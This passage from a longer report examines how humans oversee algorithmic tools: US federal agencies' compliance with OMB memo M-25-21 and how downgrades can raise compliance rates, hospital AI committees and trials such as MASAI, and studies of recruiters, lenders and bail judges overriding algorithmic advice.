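| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and the independent review unfinished | The use had proper guardrails, and NASA had removed uses that fell short |
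| Labor | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information | It had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| State | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two uses | It had not decommissioned any use |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A records system no longer high-impact; one deployed high-impact use still incomplete | It was still checking its uses and would correct any problems |
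| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses no longer high-impact | No reply |
| General Services Administration | No risk categories | It had not had to terminate any use |

VA had by far the most work to do, with 90 systems, and appears to have done it, at least on paper. Those systems include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. But most of the nine fields are multiple-choice, so a complete row doesn't show whether VA's tests were good enough to find a dangerous error.

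NASA's inventory contradicts its spokesperson's statement. Because the independent review was unfinished, the agency had not met the minimum requirements for its only high-impact system. M-25-21 required NASA to get a waiver or stop using the system until the review was complete, unless the system qualified as a pilot.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an update nor replied to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected this excuse because the department had known the deadline for a year. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and confirm their identity with a biometric database.

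Homeland Security posted its update late. It downgraded some uses, erased safeguard entries and retired some tools. An erased entry is hard to interpret, because the department may have abandoned the safeguard or just stopped reporting it.

### How the compliance rate can rise without new safeguards

The compliance rate is the share of deployed high-impact systems that have all the required safeguards. It is a form of coverage, and an agency can raise it by reducing the number of deployed high-impact systems.

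Suppose an agency has ten high-impact systems and has finished the work on six, so its rate is 60 per cent. It then downgrades two of the unfinished systems and retires another. The rate is now six out of seven, or 86 per cent, although the agency has not tested or reviewed anything new. Downgrading the last unfinished system would raise the rate to 100 per cent.

Withdrawing four systems probably had little effect on VA's rate. If all four had still counted and been unfinished, the rate would have been 90 out of 94, or 96 per cent, instead of 100. At Energy, the two downgrades left no deployed high-impact systems, so there was no rate to calculate. The department could truthfully say that it had no deployed high-impact system in breach of the rules, but a department that had added every safeguard could say the same.

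The denominator can shrink for a good reason. When an agency stops using a tool it can't make safe, it complies with M-25-21 and better protects the people the tool affected. The inventory should then list the tool as retired, because OMB requires agencies to keep a discontinued use on the list for one more year. A system that returns to pre-deployment should also be out of use, since that stage is for systems in development or acquisition. NASA's claim that it "removed" uses is harder to assess, because it could mean removed from service or only from the list.

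A downgrade is justified if the original label was wrong or the agency has changed how it uses the system. The Department of Energy may well have had a good reason for its downgrades. One of the downgraded uses was Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and staff commonly use such assistants for the drafting and summarising that OMB treats as routine. But the department has not confirmed this explanation. The introduction to its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* says only that the inventory complies with M-25-21, and the department did not answer FedScoop.

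The EPA's downgrade of a records management system is similar. Such a system doesn't obviously make decisions about people, but the agency mentioned only routine verification and monitoring. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) at least dates its files, which were first released on 10 February and revised on 7 April and 4 May, so anyone who saved the earlier versions can see what changed.

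Some of the Justice Department's downgrades are more worrying. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 had kept their high-risk status, 32 had lost it, and eight had gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at Justice, including some that rely on machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices or support investigations. The eight that gained high-risk status included some for healthcare billing and diagnosis.

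In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. The Biden administration's rules had also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, so a system that sorts threats could lose its high-impact status without any change in what it does. An agent may still read every report, but a serious report that the software ranks low could wait too long. The downgrade might be correct under the new definition and still remove a safeguard that people needed.

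Agencies could make these changes much easier to judge by reporting what happened to every system on the original list. The agency in the example would report that six of its ten systems complied, two were downgraded for stated reasons, one was retired and one was unfinished. Readers could then decide whether the downgrades were reasonable.

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. However, OMB's 2025 reporting instructions set a date for publishing the waivers but not the decisions. Comparing this inventory with the next may require different search terms. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains that since 29 September agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most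 official communications, although earlier policies can keep their wording.

### Why waivers are rare

Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) covers about 20 compliance plans. Most described a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver. After the April deadline, FedScoop identified one at the Energy Department. The waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the department did not consider the tool high-impact and so did not have to review it.

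The absence of waivers may mean that agencies could meet the requirements. But a waiver takes more work and draws more attention than a downgrade. The chief AI officer has to justify a waiver every year, whereas nobody has to revisit a decision that a system isn't high-impact. An agency that issues a waiver also openly admits that a high-impact system lacks a safeguard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks waivers could become more common and are worth watching as a sign of how well agencies are managing risk.

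### Hiring tools and "independent" review

On 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in recruitment are generally not high-impact. These include drafting job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer and analysing overall hiring figures. Employment decisions are presumed to be high-impact, so agencies must still examine each workflow and document their conclusion.

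OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the advice was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result has supplied a separate justification, so the AI's output is no longer the principal basis for the decision.

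MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM requires agencies to treat a use of AI as high-impact if officials approve its outputs without independently reviewing the applicant's record. Some duties, such as applying veterans' preference correctly and keeping hiring decisions auditable, apply whether or not the use is high-impact.

Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the exemption for tools that assess applicants. An AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job even if an official makes the final choice, and many agencies had already used similar reasoning in their inventories. He also pointed out, as OPM does, that calling a tool high-impact doesn't ban it.

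The classification depends on how recruiters behave, which an agency may not know. A recruiter with hundreds of applications could read the AI's summary first, glance at the résumé and believe that the review was independent. Automation bias makes this mistake likely, and training and monitoring could help reveal it. But if the agency assumes that its recruiters review each record properly, it would not classify the tool as high-impact, and M-25-21 would not require the training or monitoring.

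### Audits and disclosures since the deadline

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, have since found gaps that did not appear in the inventories. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on five deployed high-impact uses of AI that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) says that two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments completed under older guidance. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November, seven months after the deadline for stopping noncompliant systems.

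Four of the five also had no records of how staff had tested data quality. IRS teams told the auditors they had checked the data and found it suitable. Managers accepted that better records would help but had not made them a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The research division in charge of the inventory said that, as of July 2026, it had still not received implementation guidance from the Treasury.

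The audit also casts doubt on the government-wide totals. The IRS's own inventory had 225 uses in December 2025, but the register lists only 129 for the whole Treasury Department, which includes the IRS. The exclusions for research and routine office tools might explain that gap. But agencies have to report high-impact uses individually, so the exclusions would not explain why the register lists only four at the Treasury when the auditors examined five at the IRS alone.

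The FBI's published list is also well behind its actual use of AI. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, later said it had approved 139. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, which the rules allow (*FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). The FBI had completed none of the requirements for the nine deployed high-impact uses in its January list, and the Justice Department had still not posted an update. Noyes said an internal board tests each use, so the FBI may be doing more than it publishes, but outsiders can't verify that.

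The Small Business Administration is a clearer case of a system missing from the count. In May, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the agency had not consistently reported its AI uses. It had published its first inventory in March, two months late, and identified no high-impact systems. In September its inspector general drew attention to an unlisted pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Pilots can be exempt from the minimum safeguards, but agencies must still list them.

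The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent and M-25-21 lists both loan applications and fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency had also never convened its AI governance board, despite a July 2025 deadline. Managers said they had first concentrated on improving networks and other infrastructure. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve its process for identifying high-impact uses.

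## Hospital AI committees and the clinicians who use the tools

Federal agencies' inventories show whether an agency has tested a system, but rarely what happened to the people it affected. Hospitals can find this out more easily because they keep treating many of the same patients and recording their outcomes. Many hospitals also divide oversight. A committee decides which AI tools the hospital may use and checks how they perform across all its patients, while doctors and nurses decide what to do for each patient.

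### Duke's checkpoints

Duke University's health system in North Carolina runs one of the best-known committees, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. *Duke works to create AI algorithmic oversight*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the background. Hospitals were adopting predictive tools built into their electronic health records, and University of Michigan researchers had found that one of these, which predicted sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), performed worse than expected.

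The committee's co-chairs are the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of Duke's health technology division, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. The chairs of its specialist subcommittees, which cover areas such as regulation and evaluation, are also members.

The committee reviews algorithms meant for patient care, whether Duke developed them or bought them. It keeps a registry of these tools, and Duke Health describes checkpoints at four stages of a tool's life:

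- Staff design or select the tool and test it on past patients' records.
- The tool runs on current patients' data, but clinicians don't see its output.
- Staff demonstrate that it works in practice.
- The hospital deploys it and monitors it from then on.

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* calls the second stage silent evaluation. Wrong predictions at this stage can't affect anyone's care. Silent evaluation can also reveal problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a sepsis model might depend on a blood test that doctors order only once they suspect sepsis. In last year's records the result is always there, but on the ward it may arrive too late to be useful. Stanford's hospitals silently ran 12 models that predicted laboratory results. The resulting paper, *DEPLOYR*, concluded that hospitals need such trials because a model's performance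 on live data can differ from earlier estimates.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes Duke's checkpoints as stop points, and Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* says Duke's committee both reviews and approves models. The committee therefore has much more power than Axon's advisers had, but it is less clear how often it has used that power. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, reported that Duke was managing 52 models, all added since January 2021. This count is a good measure of the committee's workload, but it doesn't show how many models the committee refused.

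Monitoring may be the weaker part of the process. *AEGIS* describes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review with no specified method for detecting drift, meaning changes in patients or data that make a model less accurate. It proposes an automated alternative that continuously checks a model against fixed thresholds. The comparison favors the paper's own design, which is a reason for caution, but the concern is reasonable. If a laboratory changes its equipment a week after a review, a model could give poor predictions until the next review.

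Another large health system has published outcomes as well as a total. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications, which include tools for predicting sepsis and preventing falls. These figures count events rather than applications, so they don't give an approval rate. "Retirement" in the paper means that the hospital no longer needed the tool, and is separate from removal because of errors or poor performance, so the two retirements are not evidence that the committee caught a dangerous tool. The non-deployment is more relevant because it kept a tool away from patients. Applications already in use before the committee existed, which clinicians had relied on longest, went through a shorter review process.

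### Which hospitals test their tools

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they test at least some of it. The newest national figures on testing come from a 2024 American Hospital Association survey, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. About 2,250 non-federal acute care hospitals responded, a response rate of 51 per cent, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the whole country. Seventy-one per cent of hospitals used predictive AI within their health records.

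Of the hospitals using AI, 82 per cent had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy on local data, and 74 per cent had done so for bias. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models, with 71 per cent doing so for accuracy (up from 63 per cent in 2023) and 57 per cent for bias (up from 44 per cent). Only 58 per cent monitored all or most of their models after introducing them.

Another 15 per cent of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy, and 21 per cent did so about bias. That leaves only about 3 per cent that said they tested no models for accuracy and about 5 per cent that said they tested none for bias. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, doctors on the wards probably don't know either.

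The differences between hospitals are large.

| Type of hospital | Tests all or most models for accuracy | Tests all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59 per cent | 47 per cent |
| All other hospitals | 74 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Government-owned | 53 per cent | 43 per cent |
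| Non-profit | 72 per cent | 55 per cent |
| For-profit | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

Money explains part of this. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test their models, according to an analysis of the 2023 survey reported by Healthcare Dive. But a remote hospital with fewer than 25 beds would struggle even with a generous budget, because it may see too few sepsis cases in a year to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Hospitals in large systems could also more easily report local testing, because they could count a test on data from anywhere in the system. A rural hospital might therefore report local testing when all the patients in the test lived in a city. However, only 37 per cent of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86 per cent of those in systems, so the hospitals that test least also have fewer tools to test.

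*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the health record. It found that 47 per cent of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of evaluation (accuracy, bias and monitoring) for most or all of their models. At a third of hospitals, none of the three covered most of the models.

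"Evaluated" can also mean very different things. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 American health leaders in May and June 2026. Of those whose organisations had deployed outside companies' AI, 92 per cent said they had evaluated it. For some, this meant checking that a tool suited the staff's workflow, while others tracked accuracy, bias and clinical safety over time. The sample is too small to represent the country, but the answers suggest that a hospital could truthfully report evaluating a tool without having checked whether its predictions were right.

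The national figures on testing also leave out generative AI, which has spread fastest, because the 2024 questions about testing covered only predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 survey and found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI and 69 per cent used predictive AI. The most common use of any kind, at 73 per cent, was software that drafts clinical notes from recordings of appointments.

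Hospitals that tested AI most thoroughly were not always the first to adopt generative AI. According to figures from Everson and colleagues, 40 per cent of hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation already used it in 2024, compared with 61 per cent of those that did only one. Another 40 per cent of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year. Adoption was lowest, at 28 per cent, among hospitals that did none, so thorough testing can't be the only reason some hospitals waited.

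### A certificate for governance

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has tried to make these practices more consistent. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). Their first guidance, released on 17 September, recommended that hospitals adopt AI policies, validate tools locally and monitor them, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. The guidance also covers risk and bias assessment and the reporting of safety events. The lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is not binding.

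The Joint Commission and CHAI had planned to release a more practical playbook by the end of 2025. CHAI released a set of playbooks in June 2026, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The 2025 plan was to open certification to the more than 22,000 organisations the Joint Commission already accredits or certifies.

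The certification applies to a hospital's governance and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital could have a properly formed committee and still use a sepsis model that misses too many patients. Microsoft's ISO certificate has the same limit. Certification may still help hospitals where nobody is responsible for testing, although a voluntary scheme will probably appeal most to those that already have a committee.

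### A trial of radiologists working with AI

The strongest evidence that a human-AI arrangement can work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. This is a human-in-the-loop design because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

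Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some were already visible on the mammogram and others grew afterwards, but a screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

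| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | Significantly higher | 73.8 per cent |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5 per cent | 98.5 per cent |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the other figures come from epocrates. Earlier results from the trial showed 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists and 29 per cent more cancers detected (Kohli, *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, 2026). Women in the AI group were also less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in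 fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*).

The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it was. That is a very good result for a method that cuts the reading work by almost half. News reports often described the main result as a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses, but that difference is roughly 82 women against 93 and could be due to chance.

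MASAI tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how well the radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. The benefit might have come from giving risky mammograms more attention, from the marks on the images or from both. The results also don't automatically apply to other ways of combining radiologists and AI. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, for example, generative AI drafts radiology reports. The head of emergency radiology used to finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds and now reviews the AI's work in about 45 (Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*). His speed doesn't show whether he is as accurate as before, and MASAI didn't test this way of working.

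### Losing skill

Clinicians who work with AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

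That is about a fifth fewer, among experienced doctors and within months. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. It covered only four centres in one country, which is too few to establish how common the problem is. The result also concerns only unaided procedures, so patients may still do well as long as the AI is on.

If the effect is real, it weakens the committee's most important power, which is to withdraw a faulty tool. Care may not return to its earlier standard, because clinicians may have become less able to work without the tool. The same problem arises when the software fails for a day. Hospitals could prepare by having clinicians do some work unaided and measuring the results, much as the EDPS checklist recommends for other institutions. Colonoscopy units can do this fairly easily because many already track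 how often each doctor finds adenomas.

Skill loss and automation bias are separate problems, so a hospital could reduce one and still have the other. Automation bias affects a clinician while the tool is on and doesn't take months to develop.

### What committees and clinicians can each find

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, concludes that clinicians can't check a model's calibration or fairness at the bedside. A model is well calibrated if the risks it states match how often the outcome occurs. If it puts the risk of sepsis at 10 per cent for each of 1,000 patients, about 100 of them should develop it. If 200 do, a committee with the hospital's records can see that the model underestimates the risk. A doctor who treated ten of those patients would expect one case and might see two, which could easily be chance.

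Doctors are no better placed to notice unfairness to a whole group than the benefits office's caseworkers were. Doctors also have little reason to think about the model when it gives no warning, so missed cases are especially hard to notice on the ward. A committee can count them by checking how many of the patients who developed sepsis had not triggered an alert.

Clinicians know things that are missing from the committee's data. A nurse may know that a patient's pulse is high because he has just walked back from the bathroom. A doctor may notice that a summary describes the wrong patient's surgery. Clinicians also know whether an alert was useful. If a sepsis alert usually sounds an hour after the doctor has started antibiotics, the committee could count each alert as a correct prediction even though the staff have learned to ignore them.

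Some errors are hard to catch even when clinicians review outputs one at a time. Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, asked ChatGPT for case studies on implanting a defibrillator a few days after heart surgery, Mint reports. He already thought the procedure was safe, and the chatbot produced realistic references that supported his view. A colleague protected the patient by searching for the studies and finding that they did not exist, which an average accuracy score would not have shown. Friedman now opens the references and reads at least the abstracts.

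A discovery like this helps other patients only if somebody reports it. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). An odd result that may look like bad luck in one hospital is more likely to be caused by the tool if fifteen hospitals report it. Voluntary reports can't give an error rate, because many clinicians never report the mistakes they correct.

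### Outcomes that hospitals can measure

Hospitals have an advantage over most other institutions because they often find out later whether a decision was right. If a radiologist misses a woman's cancer, she will probably be diagnosed later, and her records will link the diagnosis to the original mammogram. A lender seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and the invented benefits office may never hear again from someone who gave up waiting. Medicine also has a long tradition of randomised trials, and hospital staff already record deaths, complications and readmissions for other reasons.

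Treatment can still hide whether an alert was correct. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. The MASAI trial avoided this kind of problem by comparing two randomly assigned groups, but few hospitals will run a trial for every tool they buy.

Many hospitals don't use the records they have. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI. Of these, 84 per cent covered planning and 60 per cent covered evaluation, but only 24 per cent dealt with improving a tool after deployment. The leaders in TechTarget's report judged a tool's value by efficiency and productivity more often than by financial return or clinical outcomes.

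Hospitals also use AI for work that has no clear medical outcome. In 2024, 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI used it to simplify or automate billing, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. A wrong bill may cause a family serious hardship without appearing in any health statistic. AI-drafted notes are even harder to assess, because no later diagnosis reveals that the software left out a symptom or added one the patient never mentioned. A hospital would have to compare a sample of the notes with the recordings to count those errors.

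## Recruiters, lenders, judges and caseworkers who can overrule an algorithm

It is hard to tell whether recruiters and judges who overrule an algorithm are correcting its mistakes or adding their own. Hospitals can often find out later whether a doctor was right to overrule a tool, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a court can't observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have turned up for trial. Researchers have still found ways to judge overrides in hiring, lending, bail and child welfare, where a person makes the final decision.

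### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which provides scientific support for EU policy, avoided the problem of missing outcomes by creating a small job market and a small loan market in which it already knew how every applicant would perform. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the experiment, which took place in Italy and Germany in 2023.

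In February of that year, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got 61 sums right on average. They also decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points that then grew to 300. They could keep everything, but on average they chose to repay 108 points. Applicants earned money from these tasks only if somebody later hired them or lent to them.

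The researchers used the results to train two AI systems for hiring and two for lending. In each pair, the "generic" system predicted performance from an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality, which reduced measured accuracy from about 92 to 84.5 per cent in lending and from about 91 to 84.5 per cent in hiring.

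That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of these, 460 got no AI advice, 474 got advice from the fair system and 477 got advice from the generic one. They all saw the same six characteristics for each applicant, and those with AI advice also saw the system's grades for the characteristics and an overall grade. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and lenders received whatever their borrower repaid. These payments averaged €6.00 for recruiters and €4.40 for lenders.

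The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had. They told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and those with the fair system that relying on it would ensure they didn't. The researchers then measured how closely the professionals followed the grades, how well the chosen applicants performed, and how much an applicant's gender and nationality affected the choice after accounting for other characteristics.

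### How the advice changed their choices

Most of the professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one.

| Professionals and advice | Average result of applicants they chose | Average result of applicants the system recommended |
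|---|---|---|
| Lenders, no advice | 109.1 points repaid | None |
| Lenders, fair system | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Lenders, generic system | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Recruiters, no advice | 59.1 correct sums | None |
| Recruiters, fair system | 59.9 correct sums | 61.2 correct sums |
| Recruiters, generic system | 59.9 correct sums | 64.8 correct sums |

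Unaided professionals did about as well as random selection would have, and having a system to consult didn't help. Most would have earned more by following its grades. However, the researchers trained the systems on the same 528 applicants and did not test them on a separate group, so the right-hand column may overstate the systems' performance.

People followed the advice only loosely, but it still affected whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The generic system made them less likely to choose Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. Removing nationality from the system's calculations didn't stop it from influencing the decision, because the person deciding could still see it.

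The team's published accounts differ on how strongly the generic system affected women. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that the system turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The full report is more cautious, describing a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal into bias against women among male professionals. It also shows that the system's grades for gender had only a marginal influence on choices. The evidence for the shift against Italians is stronger.

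Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair system could make a biased person discriminate more effectively. In their example of this idea, which comes from the economist T. A. Khan, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6. The employer dislikes hiring women and will hire one only if she is at least two points better. An accurate, unbiased system shows the employer scores of 7 and 6, so the man gets the job. Without the system, the employer has to guess, and might guess 8 for the woman and 5 for the man and so hire her.

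The experiment found no consistent sign of this. Before making any choices, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and those who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often. But this effect was about the same size with the fair system, the generic system and no system, so the fair system neither amplified nor reduced the influence of personal bias.

### Why the fair system was not more trusted

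The professionals apparently didn't see the fair system as fairer. After making their choices, they rated both systems similarly for fairness, even though the researchers had explained the difference. Many had passed comprehension checks that excluded hundreds of other volunteers, so inattention probably doesn't fully explain this.

Many of the recruiters may also not have objected to what the generic system did. Only 17 per cent had called an applicant's gender irrelevant to their choice, and only 10 per cent had said the same of nationality. They said fairness and efficiency were roughly equally important to them. The payments rewarded only efficiency, and the generic system predicted better, so a recruiter who cared mildly about fairness had no financial reason to prefer the fair system.

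The way the system displayed its advice may have put people off both versions. The screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic, which made it look as though the system simply added up the grades. In later interviews, professionals said that they, unlike the AI, could consider how an applicant's circumstances fitted together. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that their display encouraged this mistaken belief about the AI. The professionals also doubted that software could judge a job interview, which they considered one of the most important parts of hiring.

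Interviews with 13 of the participants also suggest that company norms influence their decisions. Several said they would follow their employer's strategy even if it conflicted with their own view of what was fair. One German participant asked whose side the system was supposed to take, and said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Another said that whether to favour certain applicants depended on company policy. People who think this way will probably accept a discriminatory recommendation if it seems to serve the business, and may see no reason to report it.

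Company norms could also protect applicants. An Italian recruiter said non-discrimination is now practically an obligation in hiring, and recruiters who follow company policy would presumably follow a non-discrimination policy too. But a formal policy may not be enough. Although 71 per cent of the professionals worked for companies with a diversity policy, most still considered gender and nationality relevant to their choices.

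The interviews are much weaker evidence than the experiment. The interviewees were volunteers, and the researchers did not vary how strict participants' employers were. The interviews therefore offer a plausible explanation for their choices but can't show that company norms caused them.

People's accounts of their own decisions were also unreliable. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than other participants to have followed its recommendations. An institution that asks its reviewers whether they exercise independent judgment may therefore learn very little about whether they do.

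### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail before trial, and in many places they see a computer-generated risk score first. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that had used such scores since the mid-2000s. Their data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, and the city used the version of the tool they studied until early 2020.

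The tool, simple by today's standards, added up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of previous convictions. Judges saw one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. They also received information that the tool ignored, including details of the charges and the defendant's address. By law, they could consider only the risk of those two outcomes, which the researchers call misconduct.

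Comparing judges by how many of their released defendants misbehave would be unfair, because a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will always look good. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the judge's misconduct rate with the rate expected from releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in strictness would have the same misconduct rate, so any difference would reflect skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

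But the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody could see how they would have behaved. The researchers solved this problem by using the fact that the city assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so that all judges saw similar people. An invented example shows how this works:

- A judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18 per cent of those she releases miss court or are arrested again.
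- The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. This judge detained some of them, but other judges released more of that low-score group.
- Judges who released 85 per cent of the group had a misconduct rate of 13 per cent, and those who released 95 per cent had a rate of 15 per cent.
- If the trend continues, releasing the whole group would give a rate of 16 per cent.

The judge's 18 per cent is worse than the algorithm's estimated 16 per cent, so her overrides made her decisions less accurate. Because she released as many people as the algorithm would have, she must have jailed some safer defendants in place of the riskier ones she let go.

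The method depends on the trend continuing to 100 per cent. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extending it and got similar results. They also showed that, without the random assignment, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

### The judges who did better

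Angelova and colleagues, in a study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

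The better judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in their records, so a court that tracked only override rates could not have identified the better judges.

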